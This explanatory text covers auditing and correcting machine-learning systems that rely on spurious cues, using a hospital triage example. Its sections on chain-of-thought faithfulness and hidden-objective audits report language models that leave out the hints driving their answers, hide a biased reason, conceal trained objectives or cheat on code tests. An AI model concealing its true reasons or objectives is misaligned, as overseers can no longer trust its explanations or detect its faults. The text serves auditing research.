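Their best-known result concerns two classifiers for everyday photographs, a neural network and an older kind of program called a Fisher vector classifier. The two recognised horses almost equally well, scoring 81.60% and 80.45% on a standard test. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse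 when the researchers cut the tag out of a horse photograph, and it changed its answer from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car.

Researchers had used this collection of photographs for almost a decade without noticing the tags. The test photographs had them too, so held-out accuracy could not reveal the problem. Such failures are often named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans responded to the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

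The neural network had a fault of its own. It needed square images, so the developers' software padded the edges of each photograph. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise them. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the network's maps by hand for all 20 kinds of object. They discovered it only after writing software that groups similar maps, which showed that the network recognised aeroplanes in several distinct ways. An auditor who reads a few dozen maps could easily overlook a cue that appears in one group of cases.

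### When the examiner does not know what to look for

The source tag was easy to recognise as a mistake once a map highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a harder situation by planting cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each set of training images, they added a small tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class only. For example, they put a hospital's initials on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

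They then checked whether the trained models used the cue by adding it to images that a model had assigned to other classes. They called the model faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted cue, and sound if less than 10% did.

When an image contained the tag or the stripes, the faulty models' maps usually highlighted them. None of the four mapping methods reliably revealed the blur. Maps are also little help if the auditor chooses images without the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates this with a planted patch that caused a model to misclassify animals. The misclassified test image did not contain the patch, so a map of it could not show the cause, and the researchers had to trace the error back to the training images.

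False alarms may be a bigger problem. The table shows how closely each method's maps of tagged dog photographs matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Mapping method | Faulty model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model used it, and the plain gradient maps highlighted it more strongly when the model ignored it. The gap was wider for the hand X-rays, but the maps for models that ignored the tag still matched it moderately well.

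*Feature salience* (2026) offers a possible explanation: maps tend to favour whatever stands out visually, whether or not it helps with the task. A brain lesion often stands out from the tissue around it, so a map that highlights the lesion may say little about how the model reached its diagnosis. The paper calls for researchers to re-examine earlier successes with this in mind. The objection does not apply to the horse tag, because the classifier's answers changed when Lapuschkin and colleagues removed and inserted it.

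Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group saw influence maps, another saw the training images that had most affected a prediction, and a third saw concept scores, which measure how much the model depends on features people named in advance. A control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings for the faulty model follow.

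| What participants saw | Not warned about spurious cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Influence maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Among warned participants, only the group given concept scores clearly rejected it, and those scores can include a tag only if someone already suspects it. All three explanations lowered the unwarned participants' ratings by a point, so the paper is slightly too harsh in calling the methods ineffective. But people who saw the training images also gave the sound model a 3, so they had become more cautious but could not tell the two models apart.

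*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods when nobody knows which spurious cue a model has learned, and argues that some methods may be effective after all. The disagreement is partly about what counts as effective. Explanations from a faulty model can differ measurably from those of a sound one, but an auditor usually has only one model and needs to know what is wrong with it.

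### Planting a fault to test the audit

In a *planted-cue test*, a developer builds a known fault into some systems and counts how often reviewers find it. The test can measure how well any kind of audit works, including interviews and checks using altered cases.

A hospital could add a meaningless field to its triage records, such as the colour of the form, and make "blue" common among urgent patients and rare among the rest. It would train several systems on these records and several on the originals. Before the test, it would change the colour in some cases to confirm that the first group of systems had learned to use it. Reviewers would then audit all the systems without knowing which had the planted fault or how many there were. The hospital needs two figures:

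detection rate = planted faults found / all planted faults,

false-alarm rate = sound systems called faulty / all sound systems.

Reviewers who judged every system faulty would have a perfect detection rate, so that rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A system trained on the original records may have a real fault that nobody knew about, so the hospital should test an unexpected finding before counting it as a false alarm.

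The detection rate also depends on which faults the hospital plants. A coloured form is easier to spot than a delay between two blood tests. If the hospital mainly worries about traces of a doctor's suspicion, it should plant a similar fault, such as time stamps that are a few minutes late for urgent patients.

### Written reasons that leave out the hint

A language model can write its reasons in plain English, which an expert can check more easily than a coloured map. Researchers call the reasoning that a model writes before its answer a *chain of thought*. But this text is also an output of the model, and it may not describe what produced the answer.

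In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations gave other reasons.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a related test on reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought, and published it as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In such tests, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question and, when the hint influences the answer, check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Anthropic found that models do not always mention a hint they have used. *Lie to Me* (2026) follows Anthropic's design, with six kinds of hint that all point to the same wrong answer. These include a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, a claim that the model chose this answer before, and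 placing the wrong answer at position A. How often models mention a hint depends partly on its wording. *Lie to Me* warns that its hints, which are more explicit than Anthropic's, may both sway more answers and be mentioned more often.

What an auditor finds also depends on which text they read. Many reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 openly available models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in the working text but not in the answer. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. An auditor who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases. A hospital that uses such a model should keep the working text if the supplier provides it.

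*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", since any explanation leaves something out and the steps it includes may be genuine. But it is less reassuring for an auditor, who reads the reasoning to find cues the system should not be using.

Some evidence also supports reading the reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored several leading models on whether a person could follow their reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The models did well on both. But an argument can be complete in this sense and still omit the factor that decided the outcome. A loan refusal that cites the applicant's debts may be an adequate argument even if the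 model would have approved an applicant with the same debts and a different name.

### Cues that shape the argument

Most hint tests use questions that a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning it does write may only justify an answer it had already reached. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model will reveal more of what influenced it on harder problems, where it needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer.

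Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with several tasks, including the diagnosis of ten thyroid conditions from 22 details about each patient. They looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first. They then removed one detail, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model was still correct. The share of correct answers that must have depended on the detail is at least

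R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

where p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the detail and p₀ the rate without it. If a model is correct 50% of the time when the case states the patient's sex and 40% when it does not, R is 10/50, or 20%.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, R averaged 19% for sex and 24% for a field called "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone). The model's chains of thought almost never used either as a reason. Some began by repeating the patient's details, but Bürger and colleagues counted a detail only if the model used it in its argument.

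These averages cover only cases in which removing the detail lowered the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points. The models were also small, with at most 31 billion parameters. Sex can be a legitimate cue in a diagnosis, so the result shows that the stated reasons left it out, but not necessarily that the decisions were bad.

A further experiment suggests that the patient's sex and the thyroxine field affected the model's answers mostly by changing the reasoning it wrote, even though that reasoning did not cite them. The researchers took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, added the sex to the case, and had the model answer from the old reasoning. The sex then had only about 7% of its usual effect. For the thyroxine field, the figure was about 14%.

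Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found something similar in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They had one language model propose cues from a sample of applications. They then created pairs of applications that differed in one cue and gave them to seven models. They reported a cue if it shifted decisions in one direction and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

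Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. An expert who read only one of these explanations would have seen a sensible argument about debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed when the religion did.

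A model that openly mentions a cue can still be hard to audit. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a race-related cue in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but it sometimes dismissed such details, calling one "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The study's method counts a dismissal as a mention, so it can discard a cue that the model calls irrelevant but uses anyway. An auditor should compare such statements with the results on altered cases, and rely on those results if the two disagree.

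Arcuschin and colleagues also ran a planted-cue test on their own method. They instructed a model to favour or penalise certain applicants, either secretly or while stating the reason. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. The detection rate is good, but the test included no unbiased models, so it gives no false-alarm rate in the sense used above. In ordinary use, the method can find only the cues that the first model proposes.

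Developers now publish some measurements of this kind for their own models. For each prompt, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 30 responses with an added influence to 30 without it. It uses one set of responses to select the prompts on which the influence had an effect and another to score the model, because reusing the same responses would favour effects that chance had exaggerated. Its score also penalises false positives, whereas a model could get full marks on Bürger and colleagues' score by listing every detail in the case as a reason.

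### A model with a planted objective

In the most ambitious planted-fault tests, the hidden fault is a goal rather than a single cue. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue high scores in ways its developers had not intended, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

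This shows that people can find a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are far too few to estimate a detection rate. People also cannot be retested once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

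With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write the beginnings of many documents, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Another useful technique, introduced by Marks and colleagues, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When it wrote as the user, it invented users who worked there, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users.

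Tools that examined the model's internal workings were less successful overall, though they helped with some models. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one of these tools identified features related to programming problems. The agent still failed to guess the behaviour because it then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In other investigations, the agent did not use the tools it had. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did so.

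Half the models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and the other half from conversations that demonstrated it. The models trained on demonstrations, which are closer to a system that learns from experts, were harder to audit. When those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the agent's average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

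A triage system trained on a nurse's decisions should be easier to audit in one respect, because nobody has trained it to conceal anything. But its faults would be accidental by-products of the recorded decisions, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours instilled on purpose by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. The scoring was also generous, since the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A hospital that received ten suspected faults for every system would have to check them all.

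### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a hospital tests its reviewers with planted cues and finds that they flag 60% of faulty systems and wrongly flag 20% of sound ones. If 30 of every 100 systems have a fault, the reviewers will flag 18 faulty systems and 14 sound ones. A flagged system is only slightly more likely to be faulty than sound, so before rejecting or retraining it, the hospital should alter the suspected cue to check whether the system relies on it.

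The reviewers will clear the other 68 systems, of which 12 are faulty. Their approval lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to about 18%, which is useful but not enough to justify installing a triage system. The 18% figure also holds only if real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the reviewers find only 30% of real faults, they will clear 77 systems, of which 21 (about 27%) will be faulty, and the hospital will learn almost nothing from their approval.

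## Having experts correct the system

If an audit shows that the hospital's triage system relies on the blood culture tick and mostly ignores confusion, the hospital has to decide what to ask the nurses to correct.

A nurse can correct the system's decisions. If it marks a confused patient "not urgent", she changes this to "urgent", and the developer trains the system on the corrected case. This works best when the system fails in situations that the original record hardly covers.

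The expert can also correct the system's reasons. The system may mark a patient urgent because of the tick, when she would do so because of his pulse and breathing. Since they reach the same decision, she has no decision to correct, and the fault remains unless she can tell the system that the tick should not count.

She can also correct the cue list, which is the information the system receives. If she relies on skin colour and nobody records it, the system cannot learn to use it until the hospital starts recording it, however many decisions or reasons she corrects.

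### Correcting decisions in the situations the system reaches

The standard method for correcting decisions is *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation". It comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that also gives the T² limit on compounding errors. It works as follows:

1. The expert does the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recorded demonstrations.
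2. The policy does the task itself, and the developer records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert says what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. The developer adds her answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 several times, then keeps the policy that does best in validation, which may not be the last one.

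In the early rounds, the expert can also make some of the decisions herself, at random moments. Otherwise a poor first policy may spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach, and she would waste her answers on them.

One test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. When the policy learned only from laps a person had driven, extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about one lap each, and never fell after 15.

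In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never demonstrated how to get away. Under DAgger, the policy also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then showed it what to do in those positions. The best version travelled an average of about 3,030 units on stages around 4,250 units long, so it still often failed to finish.

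In a third test, mistakes had much less effect on later inputs. The policy read handwritten words one letter at a time, and a mistake only gave it a wrong previous letter when it read the next one. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Triage is more like this task than like racing, since one patient's priority has little effect on the next patient's symptoms. A hospital can therefore expect less from this part of the method, although new answers can still help if its patients have changed since the original recording.

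### What the guarantee requires

Stéphane Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε + a remainder.

Here T is the number of steps in the task, and extra cost can be read as the number of additional wrong steps. ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations that the trained policies got into, and u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The remainder gets smaller with more rounds.

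In a task with 50 steps and an error rate of 0.001, ignoring the remainder, the limit is 0.05 wrong steps per task if a mistake affects only the step on which it happens (u is 1). If the expert needs five steps to recover, u is 5 and the limit is 0.25. If nobody can recover, u is 50 and the limit is 2.5, the same as the worst case for a policy that only copies recorded demonstrations. DAgger's error therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task only when mistakes are recoverable.

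The two error rates also apply to different situations. A policy may have an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's own demonstrations but a higher one in the awkward positions a learner gets into, so the improvement can be smaller than these figures suggest.

The expert must also be able to give good answers about situations she would never have caused. A driver can usually say how to get out of a skid, but a surgeon may not be able to say reliably what to do after a cut that no surgeon would have made.

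The learning method's average error over the rounds must also approach that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. Mathematicians can prove this for simple models, such as the linear ones in the kart and Mario tests, but not for neural networks in general. The limit is useful only if ε is small. If the nurse relies on skin colour and the system never receives that information, ε will stay high however many rounds she completes.

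### Letting the expert take over

In the basic method, the expert says what she would do in situations she does not control. This is awkward for a driver, who would have to keep saying how she would steer while the car went somewhere else, and with a real car it could also be dangerous. In a common variant, the expert watches the system, takes over when she thinks it necessary and hands back control afterwards. The developer then trains the system on what she did.

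In *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) used human takeovers to improve a robot. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a large model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The robot first learned from existing data, including demonstrations. It then practised each task while people sometimes took over by remote control, and the company trained it on both its own attempts and their corrections. The training data indicated how much better or worse than expected each action was, so the robot could also learn from its failures.

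The resulting robot could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso drinks on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains came from the whole method, however. The robot also learned from its own successes and failures, and might have improved considerably without any takeovers.

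A takeover is also harder to interpret than an answer. If the expert does nothing, she may have been about to do the same thing as the system, she may have found its action merely tolerable, or she may not have been paying attention. If she takes over late, the system probably started going wrong in the seconds before, when the record shows no objection. A developer who treats every uninterrupted stretch as approved work will train the system to repeat some of its mistakes.

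### Asking only where the explanations disagree

Experts' time is expensive, and DAgger uses much of it on questions whose answers the developer could have guessed. De Haan and colleagues looked for a way to ask fewer questions and also learn which cues the expert uses.

Each cue either influences the expert or doesn't, so 14 cues give 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible lists of real causes. The researchers trained one network that could act using only the cues on any given list. In training, they drew a list at random, blanked every cue not on it, and had the network predict the expert's action from the remaining cues. Afterwards, they could give the network any list and see how a system that relied only on those cues would behave.

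They then let the network act with randomly chosen lists, recorded the situations it reached, and measured how much its actions in each situation varied from list to list. They asked the expert what to do only in the situations where the actions varied most. The best list was the one whose actions came closest to the expert's answers. To avoid trying every list, they assumed that each cue adds a fixed amount to a list's score, so they could estimate those amounts from a sample of lists.

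In triage, one list might contain only the blood culture tick, and another the pulse, the breathing rate and confusion. Both would mark a very sick patient with a blood culture tick as urgent, so asking the nurse about him wouldn't help choose between them. One question about a patient who has the tick but is otherwise well would be enough to tell them apart.

The method identified the real causes of the expert's actions on two simulated control tasks, the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot. It also scored higher than DAgger while asking far fewer questions. DAgger needed hundreds of questions for the car and tens of thousands for the robot to reach similar scores. But asking questions recovered only part of the performance lost to the misleading cue. The experts were also programs that answered consistently, and nurses who sometimes contradict themselves would have to answer more questions.

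Asking the expert did not work on the three Atari games. de Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to a good score, because a list can match most of the expert's moves and still miss the few that decide the game. The systems did much better on all three games when the researchers chose lists by the points scored with them in play. A hospital could not safely do the same, because it would have to try rival triage systems on patients and count the harm.

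Real and spurious cues also have to be in separate inputs. For the hill-climbing car, the researchers mixed the three inputs so that each number combined the position, the speed and the previous action. After 20 questions to the expert, the average score was −165, worse than the −140 with unmixed inputs. Removing a mixed input removes useful information along with the misleading part. Photographs and free text have the same problem, since no single pixel or letter corresponds to a cue.

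### Rules that grow by exception

In another approach, called *ripple-down rules*, the expert gives a reason every time she rejects a conclusion. The method grew out of Garvan ES1, an early medical expert system that added clinical comments to blood test reports for general practitioners. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) recounts that the people who looked after the system found its rules frustrating to maintain. With ripple-down rules, the expert can add rules herself, one case at a time, while the system is in use.

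Richards explains the method using animals as an example. The system starts with no knowledge. An expert shows it a frog, which croaks and reproduces in water, and adds the rule "if it croaks, it is a frog". The expert then shows it a leopard and adds the rule "if it has black spots, it is a leopard". The system applies this second rule only to animals that do not croak.

Next comes a toad. It croaks, reproduces in water, has black spots and has short back legs. The system concludes that it is a frog, and the expert rejects this. To correct the conclusion, she has to choose a feature that separates the toad from the frog that led to the first rule. The two cases differ in their back legs and their spots. Suppose she chooses the legs. The rules are now:

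- If it croaks, it is a frog.
  - Except that if it has short back legs, it is a toad.
- Otherwise, if it has black spots, it is a leopard.

The original frog rule stays unchanged, and the new rule applies only to animals that croak. The system stores the toad with its rule, just as it stored the frog, as a case to compare with later exceptions. Because the new rule must distinguish the toad from the frog, it cannot change the correct answer about the frog.

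Correcting the system requires much less of the expert than giving a general account of how she decides. Kang, Compton and Preston (1998), in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, observe that experts usually judge cases well but are not good at stating their knowledge abstractly, and that the situation can influence their explanations. Richards describes a stronger view, that experts never explain how they reached a conclusion but only justify it in a way that fits the case in front of them.

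If that is right, the rules are a collection of justifications, and an auditor should not read them as a description of the expert's thinking. The method guarantees that the chosen feature separates two particular cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the feature is the reason for the expert's decision. The expert could equally have chosen the toad's black spots. That rule would have classified both animals correctly, and nobody would have noticed the mistake until the system was given a spotted frog.

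### The record in pathology laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use, PEIRS, helped interpret hospital blood tests. In nine months, its users created more than 950 rules, or about five per working day. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his normal duties and needed no programming skills.

Later commercial systems grew much larger. Paul Compton and colleagues, in *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), report that one laboratory added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, while its systems interpreted six million cases. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) uses several years of activity logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that sold the software. Experts were still adding rules years after they began, and could add a rule very quickly, no matter how large or old the collection was.

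This is good evidence that busy specialists will keep correcting a system if each correction takes little effort, but much weaker evidence that the system is right. A pathologist may add a rule because the old ones were wrong, because medical advice has changed, or because she prefers different wording, and a count of rules does not show which.

The amount of human checking also affects how many mistakes get corrected. Beamtree (2023), a company that sells ripple-down software to laboratories, describes a study of 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories in 2011. The software released 85.4% of them without a manual check. That figure measures the work saved, not the accuracy of the reports. About 1.1 million reports went to a person who could correct them. A mistake in the other 6.4 million would have led to a new rule only if someone noticed it later.

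A developer could also place rules of this kind on top of a neural network, so that an exception overrides the network's decision. The correction would take effect immediately and remain readable. But the network would not change, so any case outside the exceptions would still get its original decision.

### Training against a marked cue

To change the network itself, the developer can include the expert's objections in training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed a method for this. (The first author is Andrew Ross, not the Stéphane Ross of DAgger.) For each case, an expert marks the inputs that should not matter. Training then minimises

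loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (sensitivity to each marked input)²,

together with a standard term that keeps the network's weights small. Sensitivity means how much the output would change if that input changed slightly. If the network relies on a marked input, the second term grows, so training pushes it towards other ways of predicting the answer. The number λ sets how strongly.

The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits to which they had added a small grey square. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the test score rose to about 96%, the same as that of a network trained on the original digits.

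The expert needs to mark only some of the cases. On a set of simple coloured images, marking about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the total, was enough to make the network switch from one rule to another. When every training batch included marked examples, 50 were enough.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, compared this penalty with a simpler correction. They copied each training image, replaced the irrelevant part at random and kept the correct answer. Training on many such copies teaches the network that this part does not predict the answer. On pictures of clothing with a similar misleading patch, accuracy on the test images was 48% without correction. One altered copy per image raised it to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%, the same as with the penalty. Software simulated the expert in this test and always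 identified the whole misleading patch, which a person might not.

Altered copies suit a field such as the blood culture tick particularly well, because the penalty measures the effect of a slight change and a tick is either there or not. The developer can copy each patient's record, set the tick at random and keep the nurse's decision. This is valid only if she would have made the same decision either way, so she should judge altered cases before the developer uses them in training.

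### Sugar beet leaves on the wrong background

In their most realistic test, Schramowski and colleagues trained a network to detect a disease of sugar beet. They cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on a nutrient jelly and photographed them with a camera that records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. The network distinguished infected from healthy discs with 99% accuracy, but it recognised the infected ones largely by the jelly, which reflected light differently under infected leaves.

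A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for the network's decision, so the researchers could mark it in every image. After retraining, the network focused on the leaf, often on the disease spots, and its accuracy fell to 95%.

The correction seems to make the network perform worse on the original images. To test whether the network had become better at detecting disease, the researchers replaced the background in the test images with a uniform value.

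| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by its own average | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did better on both altered sets, by 6 points on one and 32 on the other. In the bottom row, the original network did no better than chance. Its true accuracy on leaves without the jelly is unknown, since neither replacement is a photograph of a leaf in a field.

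Correction failed on a second network, trained on ordinary colour images. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and it kept using the background at every setting the researchers tried. An ordinary camera cannot record many of the useful differences between healthy and diseased leaves, so this network had less to use in place of the jelly. For a correction to work, the data must also contain better evidence for the system to use.

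### When the expert does not know the right reason

Both methods assume that the expert can recognise a wrong reason, but Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that even scientific experts do not always know the reasons for a prediction. If a nurse wrongly marks confusion as irrelevant, training will teach the system to ignore one of its best signs.

Andrew Ross and colleagues offer a partial answer. They train one network, find the inputs it relies on most, and train a second with a penalty for relying on those inputs. They then train a third with a penalty on both networks' main inputs, and so on. An expert can compare the resulting networks and choose the one that seems to rely on the most sensible inputs. On the digits with grey squares, the second network did not rely on the squares, even though nobody had marked them. Some later networks did rely on them again, so the last network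 in the series is not necessarily the best.

An expert's opinion of the system's reasons also depends on how accurately the software displays them. The maps in the hand X-ray and dog experiments often highlighted a planted tag that the network ignored. An expert who corrected those maps would have spent her time on a fault the network did not have.

### Changing what the system receives

Removing a field from the inputs looks like a simpler way to deal with a bad cue. It is the obvious step when the law forbids using the cue, or when the information would not yet exist at the time of the decision. CIVIL goes further and blacks out everything the teacher does not mark or mention.

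Andrew Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty to deletion because people's marks may be imprecise and many features matter only in some cases. Deletion may also fail if a backup cue, such as the antibiotics field, carries the same information. The developer can check for this by training a separate model to predict the deleted field from the remaining ones. If that model succeeds, the information is still available, and the nurses have more fields to consider.

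Adding a cue takes longer. If the hospital starts to record skin colour in May, the 1,000 older records will have no entry for it. The system can learn how the nurses use it only from later cases, and the developer should not let the system use a missing entry as a sign that a case is old.

### Corrected answers with the old cue inside

A system that relies on the tick will label everyone at the front desk "not urgent", because no patient there has a tick yet. Suppose a nurse reviews the system's labels for 1,000 new patients there and corrects 200 of them, and the developer retrains the system on the old and new cases together.

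Among patients without a tick, 210 of 1,800 are now urgent, compared with 10 of 800 before. The system has to use other signs to identify these urgent patients, and may learn to use pulse and breathing well. But the records of the 200 patients with a tick have not changed, and 190 of them are still urgent. The nurse's corrections have fixed the decisions she saw but left the wrong cue in place, so if a family doctor later orders a blood culture before sending a patient in, the system will probably mark that patient urgent because of the tick.

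The same would happen in a laboratory that reviewed only unusual reports. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes the aim of a system that recognises when a case is beyond its competence and asks for help. This would usefully direct experts to unfamiliar cases, but a spurious cue often makes a case look familiar. The front-desk patients all had a blank field, as did 80% of patients in the original record, so a warning based on that field would not have alerted anyone. Experts should therefore also review a random sample of the cases the system handles without difficulty.

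### Reviewers who accept wrong outputs

All of these methods depend on the expert noticing that something is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%.

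More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. They were in an experiment, so they may have been more or less careful than they are with patients. For a correction scheme, the direction of the effect matters more than the exact percentages. If an expert sees the system's answer first, her agreement is poor evidence that the answer is right.

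Showing the system's reasons may make people more critical. Schramowski and colleagues told 106 people the correct rule for sorting small black-and-white patterns, then showed them a simulated AI whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. People who saw only its answers came to trust it as it improved, but those who saw explanations that pointed to a wrong rule did not, even when every answer was correct. However, these participants could easily spot a wrong explanation because they already knew the right rule and it had only two parts. A nurse would find it much harder to spot a mistake in a plausible paragraph about a patient. The participants also only rated their trust and had nothing to correct.

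Mistakes that reviewers miss can get into the training data. Suppose the system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, and the reviewing nurse corrects 30. If the developer treats every reviewed case as her own decision, the new training data will contain 20 of the system's errors under her name. The recorded error rate will also be 3%, when the real rate is 5%.

The hospital can reduce this by having nurses decide a random sample of cases before they see the system's answer. It can also add known errors to the ordinary review queue and count how many the nurses catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the hospital knows that nurses correct well under the number of mistakes the system makes.

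Two nurses may correct the same kind of case in opposite directions. With ripple-down rules, one nurse's exception can reverse another's, and a retrained system may follow whoever reviewed more cases. The hospital should settle such conflicts before the developer retrains the system.

### Checking a correction and deciding when to stop

A developer should test a correction on new cases, because the system has already trained on the ones that prompted it. The nurses who decide the new cases should not have seen either version's output. Suppose the old system matches the nurses on 340 of 400 new patients and the corrected one matches them on 372. The developer should also report how many decisions got better and how many got worse, for example that the correction fixed 40 and spoiled 8. If most of the 8 involve elderly patients, the higher total hides a new fault.

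Next, the auditor repeats the altered-case tests on fresh cases, for every important cue, not just the corrected one. Removing the tick might now change 4 decisions in 100 instead of 62, which is close to the nurses' rate of 3. But if removing the antibiotics field used to change 5 decisions and now changes 40, the system has only switched to another trace of the doctor's suspicion. Checking a new influence map is not enough, particularly after a penalty that trained the network to produce a cleaner map.

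Accuracy on the old record is a poor guide at this stage. It fell in the sugar beet study because using the jelly still helped on the old test images. Andrew Ross and colleagues similarly warn that if the validation cases share the misleading cue, the λ with the best validation score may correct the least. They recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal in size. If λ is much too high, the network doesn't learn the task and only guesses.

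Earlier corrections also need checking. In ripple-down rules, the cases stored with each rule provide a safeguard, but a retrained neural network has none, and a new round of training can undo an old correction. The developer can keep a file of past corrections and test the network on them after every round, but the results are not evidence of how it will perform on new patients.

Corrections may fall because the reviewers are tired or have come to trust the system, so a fall alone is not a sufficient reason to stop. Before the first round, the hospital should set limits such as the largest acceptable change rate for the tick and the smallest acceptable share of planted errors that the nurses catch. It can stop when the results on fresh cases meet these limits. Each round needs a new set of test cases, since a developer who keeps adjusting the system to the same 400 patients will eventually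 make it fit only those patients.

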